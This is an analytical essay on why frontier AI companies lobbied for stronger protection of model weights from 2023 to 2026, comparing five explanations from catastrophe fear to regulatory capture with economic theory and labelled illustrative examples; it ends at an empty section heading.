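# Why AI developers campaigned for stronger AI security: the competing explanations and the evidence

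## What the companies asked for, and five explanations of why

From 2023 to 2025, the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, urged governments and one another to protect those models from theft by anyone from disloyal employees to foreign spy agencies. Such protection is called lab security. The developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made promises at the White House, published security proposals, and asked the US government for standards and intelligence about threats.

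Lab security costs money and hinders research, yet AI companies campaigned for more of it. Observers have offered five explanations: the companies feared a catastrophe, wanted defence contracts, supported a hawkish China policy, were guarding trade secrets, or hoped to burden rivals who give their models away. Several of these could be true at once, which makes the companies' motives harder to establish.

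### What there is to steal

Stealing an AI model means copying a file of model weights, the enormous set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. These numbers hold everything the model has learned. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said the weights need protection because they embody the algorithms, data and computing power that went into them. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which newer systems have long since overtaken.

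A thief avoids that cost because the stolen model is already trained. RAND's researchers found that someone with a stolen file of weights would need only two more things. The first is computing power to run the model, which they estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). The second is the model's architecture, or how the weights fit together, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The developer could not monitor the thief's use of the model or cut it off, because those controls run on the developer's own servers. A hobbyist with a laptop could do little with a file that runs to terabytes, but a state or a company with enough suitable chips could run the model almost immediately.

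OpenAI pointed out that it cannot keep its weights offline, as owners of cryptocurrency can do with "cold wallets" that never connect to the internet. To run ChatGPT, it must load the weights onto machines that anyone with an internet connection can query, and to develop new models, it must give its researchers access to the weights. RAND's researchers counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, and cited incidents at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

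Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. They are much smaller than a weights file, and an engineer can take them out of the building by memorizing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that these methods needed protection sooner than the weights did. He thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not help China much without the methods used to train it. He guessed that the methods American labs were about to discover could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas export controls (here, US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China) raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. These are his own rough estimates, and the labs had not yet invented most of the methods.

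Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. The weights never leave their owner's servers, so securing the file does not prevent distillation. The owner needs other measures, such as a cap on how many queries one account can send. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones, and that some people accused it of having trained an earlier model on ChatGPT's outputs. The author was more worried that a Chinese company could obtain an unreleased American model by theft and then distil it into cheap products.

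Some developers choose to publish their models' weights, which is called open release. Nobody has to steal the resulting open-weight model, because anyone may download, run and modify it. RAND's researchers observed that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. Security still matters before publication, while the developer is deciding whether the model is safe to release.

### The campaign, from July 2023 to March 2025

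On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) says that the company advocated for the commitments as well as joining them.

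Government officials were worried too. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. According to Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, the government had already briefed the labs on the threat.

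Anthropic followed on 25 July 2023 with *Frontier Model Security*, which called for security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". The company suggested that the US government begin with voluntary arrangements and later use its purchasing or regulatory powers to make some measures compulsory. It also wanted the government to treat advanced AI as something like critical infrastructure, a category that includes banking.

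On 3 May 2024, OpenAI published a list of six security measures for the buildings, networks and chips that run advanced AI. One was to use chips that would keep a model's weights encrypted until they were loaded.

At the end of the same month, RAND published its report on securing model weights. The report described 38 ways of attacking a lab, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also gave the debate a common scale by defining five security levels, based on how strong an attacker a system could probably defeat. The industry had some part in the report, since 14 of the 32 experts RAND interviewed worked at frontier AI companies.

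| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Example of a measure at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less chance of copying them |
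| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

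In June 2024, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published Situational Awareness. In its chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", he accused the leading labs of treating security as an afterthought and argued that only the government had the means to protect them from a determined state.

The Trump administration then invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and the developers replied in March 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote on 6 March to ask for lab security standards. eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House* reported that it also asked for the sharing of classified information, and Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, highlighted its requests for tighter chip export controls and government testing of models. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that develops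 shared safety and security practices for its member firms, submitted its *FMF Response* (2025) a day later.

Not every respondent wanted closed models. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, told the administration that an open ecosystem was good for the US economy and that the government should favour open models in its own work. The finished *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave both sides some of what they wanted. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and promised a "supportive environment for open models". Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to security and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission.

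"The developers" is therefore a loose term. OpenAI and Anthropic did most of the public campaigning on model theft, and Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* describes the company as "a consistent advocate" of stronger controls at frontier labs. Google DeepMind is included because it is a leading developer. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments, but both also rent computing power to other AI companies. Meta signed too, although it published the weights of its Llama models. The commitments allowed this because their wording covered only unreleased weights.

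### Five explanations

Anthropic's explanation is fear of catastrophe. It wrote in 2023 that future models could "upend economic and national security affairs", and in March 2025 it said it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If that is right, testing and safeguards fail once a terrorist group or a reckless government obtains the model's weights. Aschenbrenner added an argument for why a company with this fear would lobby as well as improve its own security. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses ground to competitors that do not, so it has reason to want the same burden on everyone.

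The defence-contract explanation is that the companies campaigned for stronger security because it would benefit them financially. Once the government regards a model as a strategic asset, it has a reason to help pay for guarding it, and a firm with secure buildings and vetted staff is well placed to win military and intelligence work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, described a similar benefit in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He recommended treating security spending as a joint investment with the government, which would strengthen the leading labs "financially through federal partnerships". Arnold meant this as a point in favour of his proposal and accused no one of seeking the money. The explanation also assumes that the companies saw the same advantage and campaigned because of it.

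A public statement by OpenAI fits the China explanation. On 13 March 2025, in a statement reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), the company said that the government's plan should ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The reasoning is that America's lead rests on expensive chips and difficult research, and that a rival who steals the results gets the benefit of both. Supporters of this explanation differ over whether the companies themselves believe that the United States must win, or have only noticed that the people who write export controls and chair congressional committees believe it.

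According to the trade-secret explanation, developers were simply protecting what they sell, as companies always have. A competitor that obtained a model's weights could offer the same product without having paid to create it. RAND wrote that "there has always been a commercial motivation to secure AI models," and added that possible national security risks had introduced another. The developers' own statements fit this explanation. The 2023 signatories agreed to protect weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that developers needed assurance that their intellectual property was safe with the firms that host it. On this view, developers talk about national security to get the state to help protect their private property.

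The most hostile explanation is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation to serve an industry rather than the public. Its best-known proponent is David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar when he wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was complaining about state AI laws and the harm he thought they did to startups, and did not single out security. But the argument is particularly strong when applied to security, because a large company with closed models can afford to meet a strict rule on guarding weights and a startup may not be able to. A developer that wants to publish its weights could not comply at all if the rule covered the models it meant to release. Such a rule would be a regulatory moat, meaning that it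 would protect established companies because their rivals found it harder to obey.

Any of the five explanations can be combined with the charge that the warnings are publicity. A company that says foreign spies covet its product is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful. OpenAI introduced its six measures by calling AI "the most strategic and sought after technology of our time", which would work equally well as advertising. Sacks's accusation of "fear-mongering" comes close to this charge, although he was criticizing Anthropic's influence on regulation, not its marketing.

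The companies need not all have had the same motive. Meta, which gave away model weights, had different interests from OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. Motives may also differ within a company, since a security engineer and a lobbyist can want the same policy for different reasons. OpenAI issued its May 2024 proposals as a security post, while its March 2025 submission came from Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs. The audience also changed. In 2023 the companies were dealing with an administration that had organised its requests under the headings of safety, security and trust. By March 2025 they were writing to one that wanted American dominance in AI, and they adapted their language to it. OpenAI put a quotation from President Trump about "global dominance" at the top of its submission, and Anthropic supported America's "dominance and leadership" in its first sentence.

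## What each explanation predicts

All five explanations predict that the companies would publicly ask for stronger security, so we cannot tell from the requests alone which one is right. We need diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Economists and political scientists have long faced the same problem with older industries such as oil, coal and trucking, and some of their tests also apply to AI.

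### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules work primarily for its benefit rather than to protect the public. The industry may want cash from the state, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products (butter producers wanted margarine suppressed) or help fixing prices. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

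Industries tend to win contests over regulation because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Dickinson (2026) applied it to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* and expected companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Stigler's article is now the standard reference on regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). His theory still has critics, and *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) includes "A Skeptical Note" by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

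One of Stigler's examples gives a way to test a national security argument. The United States restricted oil imports with quotas, officially to maintain domestic supply in case of war. Stigler argued that a tariff would have done this more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits of excluding foreign oil. He also asked why the refiners had not sought cash instead. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. He explained that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

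If a cheaper or less restrictive measure would protect the weights equally well, a company that only wants security should be willing to accept it. Government intelligence about hackers, for example, helps every lab that receives it, while a compulsory licence to train models would keep newcomers out. Under Stigler's theory, a profit-seeking company would usually prefer the licence. But he made an exception for industries that are hard to enter, where government money serves the existing companies just as well. Training a frontier model is so expensive that the exception may apply here, in which case a self-interested developer might be content with subsidies and contracts.

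Stigler's theory leaves little room for people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle accounted for them in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an article he published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for a day.

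In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle observed that the two groups disagree about a rule's details. Bootleggers want to limit competition, not drinking, so they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking itself. His best example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states celebrated along with most environmental groups. Yandle listed some signs of bootleggers' influence: rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. A security rule would raise the same suspicion if it required a particular system that one developer already owned, or if it applied only to companies that had not yet trained a large model.

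In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the bootleggers-and-Baptists comparison against AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and cast as the bootleggers chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competition. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast soon afterwards. Andreessen has an interest of his own, because his firm, a16z, invests in startups. The firm has said that it set up its political programme to "stand up for builders and innovators".

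It may seem odd that a company would lobby for a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed when this pays. They considered a market with one dominant company and a fringe of small rivals. If a rule makes production more expensive for the rivals, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Their condition is easiest to read in two steps, beginning with the price rise when the dominant company keeps its output unchanged:

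price rise = (rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × R))

D measures how much customers cut their purchases when the price rises, S measures how much the rivals expand production in response to the same rise, and R is the rivals' share of the market. As an invented example, suppose D is 1, S is 2 and the rivals hold 40% of the market. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by about $4.44. The dominant company profits if the rule costs it less than that per unit, and it may cost much less if the company already meets the standard. Salop and Scheffman thought that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

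The result depends heavily on whether customers can switch to another product. If D is 5 instead of 1, the same rule raises the price by only $1.38. A free model from a country the rule does not cover would have this effect. The regulatory capture explanation therefore fits rules that also restrict the use of foreign open-weight models better than it fits rules that burden only American developers.

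### What a speaker gains by calling something a security threat

Political scientists call it securitization when a speaker persuades an audience that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary politics is too slow to protect it. If the audience agrees, the speaker gains support for measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stressed in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that success proves only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the danger is real.

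An AI company's gains could include intelligence briefings, help with vetting staff, and action against foreign thieves. These benefit a company whatever its motive.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 statements about AI by US agencies, technical and scientific organisations, and the media, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. They distinguished talk of threats, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which describes more diffuse dangers and leads to precautions and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. The technical and scientific organisations tended to describe a danger to all of humanity, which would call for international cooperation.

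A company moved by fear of catastrophe should worry about dangers to people everywhere, including those caused by American users or by its own mistakes. A company committed to a hawkish China policy should describe China as the threat and the United States as the country to protect. But the companies' language is weak evidence of their motives, since they changed it when the administration changed. Language that a company kept using even though its audience disliked it would be stronger evidence.

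### Costly signals

A statement is more informative if the speaker loses something by making it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down or breaks its promise. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

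The report described four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. An AI company might promise to stop training larger models until it has reached a certain security level.
- **Sunk costs** are built into the commitment from the start. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI. Building an isolated data centre to store weights would be a similar expense.
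- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to years of outside inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the sender can offset them later. A company might develop an expensive security system and then sell it to others.

A public promise ties a company's hands only if somebody will hold the company to it. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic accused Anthropic of giving early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then pushing it. If a company can break such a promise without losing much, the promise was weak evidence that it meant to keep it.

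CSET's best-known example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a product of similar ability. CSET read the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid encouraging companies to cut corners in a hurry, as ChatGPT's release seemed to have done. It classed the lost business as an installment cost that it believed Anthropic could not recover later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is the company's own estimate, and nobody can observe how Claude would have sold if released earlier.

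The usual objection is that holding back a model is good publicity with customers, and with employees and investors who care about safety. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this a seven-year-old routine: "Scare, hype, release." (University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to selected technology partners.) If Marcus is right, the delay was closer to a reducible cost than an installment cost, and it is weaker evidence of concern than CSET thought. It is still some evidence, because the company had to give up sales before it could know how much goodwill it would earn.

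Rosenstock (2023) pointed out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies can send some signals without changing much of what they do, while costly signals may be incompatible with competitive success. Aschenbrenner's argument about labs that slow down for security illustrates this, since a developer could sincerely fear theft and still spend too little on preventing it. Rosenstock also warned against inferring the sender's intention from every signal. The same act can mean different things to employees, customers and regulators, and sometimes there is no single intention behind it.

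### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. The measure is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the initial odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

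Suppose that a company campaigns for security either out of concern about catastrophe or only to protect its trade secrets, and that the two motives seem equally likely at first. Every probability in the table is invented for illustration.

| What the company does | Probability if concerned | Probability if only keeping secrets | Odds of concern multiply by | Probability of concern, starting from 50% |
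|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the government for help with security | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Accepts a costly rule that spares its rivals | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| Refuses such a rule | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Accepts such a rule when it brings good publicity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 63% |

The request for help is weak evidence of concern, since both kinds of company would probably make it. Accepting the costly rule is much stronger evidence, even though most concerned companies in this example would refuse it. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the company was concerned would raise that to 50% on seeing it accept. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance because it is common under both explanations. The last row shows roughly how much Marcus's objection matters, since publicity gives the secret-keeping company a reason to accept the rule too.

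One decision to run a lobbying campaign can produce ten submissions, ten blog posts and a speech, so after the first few requests for government help, further ones should barely change anyone's mind. If we treated ten requests as independent, we would count the same evidence repeatedly and multiply the odds by about 3.8, nearly as much as for accepting the costly rule.

The example also assumes the company has only one of two motives, when a real company may have both. Its probabilities are judgements. People who disagree about Anthropic or OpenAI will often also disagree about how a purely self-interested company would behave, and Bayes' rule cannot resolve that disagreement.

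### The five explanations compared

The table below shows what we should expect if each explanation were the main one. These are tendencies, and a company could depart from any of them for its own reasons.

| Explanation | Which asset the company wants protected | Who bears the cost | When a contract or a competitor appears | What people say in private | Spending on its own security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
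| Fear of catastrophe | Dangerous models and the methods for building them, whoever owns them | Every developer of dangerous models, including the company itself | It keeps its position even if it loses business | They discuss the same dangers as in public | More than commercial losses would justify, and before any rule requires it |
| Defence contracts | Whatever the military customer wants secured | Mostly taxpayers | It adapts its requests and conditions to win the work | They discuss sales, clearances and procurement | Concentrated on systems for government customers |
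| China policy | Weights, algorithmic secrets and chips that China could use | Chinese companies, and American companies that sell to them | It gives up Chinese business and presses harder when Chinese labs advance | Believers talk about beating China; opportunists talk about pleasing officials | Directed at Chinese spies and insiders working for China |
| Trade secrets | Anything valuable, dangerous or not, including model outputs that others could copy | The company for its own guards; the state for investigation and prosecution | It complains about any competitor that copies, American or foreign | They discuss lost revenue and intellectual property | Up to the value of what it could lose |
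| Burdening rivals | Weights in general, including those that rivals intend to publish | Startups and open-weight developers | It asks for stricter rules when a cheap rival appears | They discuss what the rule would do to competitors | Roughly what the proposed rule demands, preferably already in place |

Fear of catastrophe and a hawkish China policy are hard to tell apart when the thief is a Chinese spy, because both predict that a company would want to stop him. They differ in that a company worried about catastrophe should also want to stop a terrorist group or a reckless American company, and should be willing to slow its own work even if that helped China compete. The desire to protect trade secrets is easier to distinguish from fear of catastrophe, because a model can be worth a lot of money and pose little danger. A company that demands equal protection for a harmless product is probably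 motivated by money.

Who bears the cost of a rule is a useful test, but it can mislead in two ways. First, the answer can change over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observed that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover a much broader range of models and eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The same rule might spare startups when it passes and burden them a few years later. Second, special treatment for small companies doesn't prove that large ones had generous motives. Under the oil import program, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to the political strength of small firms, but he still thought the industry had acquired the rule for its own benefit.

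We can judge a developer's security spending against its own potential losses. In another invented example, theft would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business, and a new system would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The system would be worth $50 million to a company that cared only about its profits. If the developer spent $200 million, it would seem to be counting harm to other people or hoping for a contract that required the system. Outsiders rarely know either the cost of the system or the value of the secrets, so they have to look at clues that are easier to observe, such as whether researchers accept inconvenient restrictions.

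Private messages are most useful for distinguishing between the explanations when they contradict what the company says in public, or when someone argues for a course that would cost it money. Other private messages are weaker evidence, even though their writers aren't performing for the public. Executives know that a court or a journalist may one day read their emails, and they can persuade themselves that whatever helps the company helps the world and sincerely tell one another so.

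### Mixed motives, and proposals that are right anyway

Andreessen thought that some of the apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, and in his 1999 article Yandle described bootleggers "in Baptist costumes". A company can fear catastrophe, want Pentagon money and dislike its open-weight rivals at the same time. It is therefore more informative to ask whether the company would have campaigned for security without a given motive than to ask which motive is the real one.

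If a developer made the same proposal two years before it had any prospect of military work, military contracts cannot have been necessary for the proposal, even if the company won some later. If the proposal appeared only after the first contract, the defence explanation is stronger. Comparing companies also helps. A developer that publishes its weights gains nothing from a rule against open release, so its support for strict security would be hard to explain as an attack on open-weight rivals.

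Sometimes two motives are each sufficient. Taking away either the contracts or the fear alone would then change nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither had any influence. It also helps to consider each request separately. Fear of theft may have started the campaign, while commercial interest shaped details of the proposal, such as a requirement for a particular kind of chip or an exemption for a particular kind of company. This fits Yandle's observation that bootleggers care about the details.

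Yandle's own theory was about why rules last. He thought neither moral arguments nor money is enough alone in politics and "It takes both." A company's commercial interest might therefore explain why its security proposal succeeded, even if it doesn't explain why people at the company wrote it.

None of this shows whether the proposal is good. Andreessen conceded, right after accusing the chief executives, that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that people should consider the arguments on their merits. Yandle gave the example of large drug companies, which benefit when the Food and Drug Administration is slow to approve their competitors' products. The companies' profits don't show whether that caution saves lives, which is a medical question. Likewise, whether a foreign spy could steal a model depends on the lab's defences and the spy's abilities.

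A company's motive matters when the public has to take its word for something. Outsiders can inspect a proposed rule, but they usually cannot inspect an unreleased model or the logs of an attempted break-in. If a company says its next model will be dangerous in the wrong hands, and would profit from being believed, we should want the claim confirmed by someone who wouldn't profit from it.

### What it would take to show capture

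Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than self-interest, and showing that a company gained is not enough to prove it. A critic has to say what rule would have served the public, then show that the actual rule differs from it in the industry's favour and that the industry's efforts caused the difference. A proposal that never becomes a rule can be at most an attempt at capture.

Stigler's study of trucking shows how much each kind of evidence can prove. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler found that three things together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks across 48 states: how many trucks farmers owned, how long the average railroad haul was (trucks competed mainly on short hauls), and how good the roads were. The pattern suggests that railroads and farmers influenced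 the rules, but it also suggests that states were protecting their roads, which was in the public interest. Stigler said that at this stage he was looking only for a match between the rules and economic interests.

Stigler's evidence from Texas and Louisiana is much stronger. Both states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves, so it is hard to think of a public purpose for the distinction. Stigler thought the railroads' part in it was beyond dispute. A lab security rule would invite the same objection if its requirements depended on a developer's business model rather than on what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

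Profit alone is weaker evidence, even when it is large, because a company can profit from a rule it had nothing to do with. Yandle gives the example of Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% on the year before. Restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl had closed millions of acres of federal forest and driven up lumber prices. The case is suspicious because Weyerhaeuser had hired wildlife biologists to look for owl habitat, but not on its own land.

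## Who would gain and who would pay under the proposed rules

If a company campaigned for security to burden its rivals, its proposals should contain something that burdens them. We can check for this because meeting any request would require somebody to do work or spend money.

### The requests, one at a time

The two practices that Anthropic recommended in July 2023 meant work for AI labs, including Anthropic. The first was to give nobody standing access to a lab's most important systems. An employee who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason, and receive it only temporarily. The second was to follow two public standards for secure software. One comes from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The other, known as SLSA, is for showing that nobody has tampered with a program on its way to the user.

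Anthropic owns neither standard, so Yandle's warning about rules that prescribe a technology applies only weakly here. The company wrote of the access controls: "Even emerging AI labs, without large enterprise resources, can implement these controls." A company that hoped to keep startups out would have had little reason to say this, unless it wanted to look harmless. But the statement covers only the access controls. A startup that can make its engineers ask each other for permission would still struggle to build the completely isolated network that RAND described for SL5.

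The table sorts the companies' main requests by who would pay and who would gain.

| Request | Made by | Who would do the work or pay | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues approve each other's access to critical systems | Anthropic, 2023 | Every frontier lab | The labs, and anyone a stolen model could harm |
| Security conditions in government purchasing, and perhaps later in regulation | Anthropic, 2023 | Labs that want government customers, then possibly all labs | Labs that already meet the conditions |
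| Chips that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded | OpenAI, 2024 | Chipmakers and data centres, then their customers | Owners of closed models |
| Lab security standards and classified information about threats | Anthropic, 2025 | Government agencies, and labs that have to comply | Labs that receive the information |
| Government testing of models | Anthropic, 2025 | Government agencies and developers of powerful models | The public, and developers who can pass easily |
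| Tighter limits on selling AI chips to China | Anthropic, 2025 | Chip companies and Chinese developers | American developers with Chinese competitors |
| A ban on Chinese models | OpenAI, 2025 | Chinese developers and their American users | American developers, especially of cheap models |

The entry about a ban rests on MLex's headline about OpenAI's submission of March 2025.

Most of these requests would either burden the company that made them or bring help that its rivals could use too. The exceptions are the chip limits and the ban. Chip limits have some connection with theft, because a thief needs computing power to run a stolen model. The ban has very little, because it would stop Americans from using Chinese models but wouldn't stop a Chinese spy from copying OpenAI's weights. It would give a thief who wanted to sell in America less reason to steal, but it wouldn't deter a government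 that wanted the model for its army. There may be other grounds for a ban, such as keeping sabotaged software out of American companies. But as a way of protecting weights it fails Stigler's test, since guarding the weights directly would work better and exclude nobody. The request for a ban is the strongest evidence in the table for the regulatory capture explanation.

### How a security rule could hurt a rival

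A cost that is the same for every company hurts small ones most. Suppose a security standard costs $50 million a year to meet. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the standard, while one with $100 million would spend half. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on the standard. In practice, some of the cost would grow with the company, because a large developer has more employees to vet and more copies of the weights to guard.

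Legislators can exempt small companies, but an exemption based on revenue would also cover a startup that had few customers but had trained a dangerous model. Thieves would have good reason to target that startup first. Someone who mainly feared catastrophe should therefore prefer a threshold based on what a model can do, even if it covered a few small companies, while someone who mainly wanted to rebut the charge of shutting out competitors should prefer one based on revenue.

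A developer cannot publish its weights and also comply with a duty to keep them secret, however much it spends, and an exemption for small companies won't help one as big as Meta. Much therefore depends on which weights the duty covers. A duty to guard *unreleased* weights, like the one in the 2023 White House commitments, lets a developer publish whenever it chooses, whereas a duty to guard the weights of every powerful model would outlaw publishing them.

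A rule could also have that effect without mentioning secrecy, for example by requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, monitor how people use it, or repair its safeguards after release. A company can do all of these things if it runs its model on its own servers, but none of them once it has let the public download the model.

### Did anyone propose a duty of secrecy for open-weight developers?

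Maginative's *Anthropic Calls for Stringent Security Safeguards for Frontier AI Models* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that "frontier AI research and models must be secured" far beyond normal commercial practice. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing any frontier model. But Anthropic was stating a principle rather than drafting a law, and four days earlier it had signed the White House commitments, which were worded more narrowly.

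Anthropic (2026) was more precise in June 2026, when it proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI. The framework defined a "critical safety incident" to include "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights", meaning that somebody copied them out without permission. A developer that publishes its own weights has given permission, so Meta could release a model's weights without having an incident under this definition.

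Open-weight developers might still worry about the rest of the definition, which also covered harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes. Anthropic defined that risk broadly enough to include a developer's contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage" through the use of its model. A developer that has published its weights has fewer ways to prevent such harm, so it is more exposed to any penalty that legislators attach.

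Compulsory testing could do more to restrict open models than any of this wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted it by the summer of 2026. The New York Times reported on 25 July that OpenAI's version could curtail open-source development. The Indian Express also ran the report, under the title *Silicon Valley splits over closing the borders to Chinese AI*.

How a testing requirement would affect open-weight models depends on how the testers work. If they examine a model with its safeguards in place, open and closed models can do equally well. If they first retrain the model to remove the safeguards, as anyone who downloaded it could, many capable open-weight models might fail. This test would be less relevant to a closed model, because its developer can refuse to let attackers retrain it. The tougher test is more realistic for an open model, but it would also help closed developers most.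 Someone worried about terrorists and someone worried about market share could both ask for it, so we can infer little about people's motives from their requests for strict testing.

None of these proposals required open-weight developers to keep their weights secret, so the regulatory capture explanation has to rely on less direct burdens, such as testing and restrictions on Chinese models.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's replies

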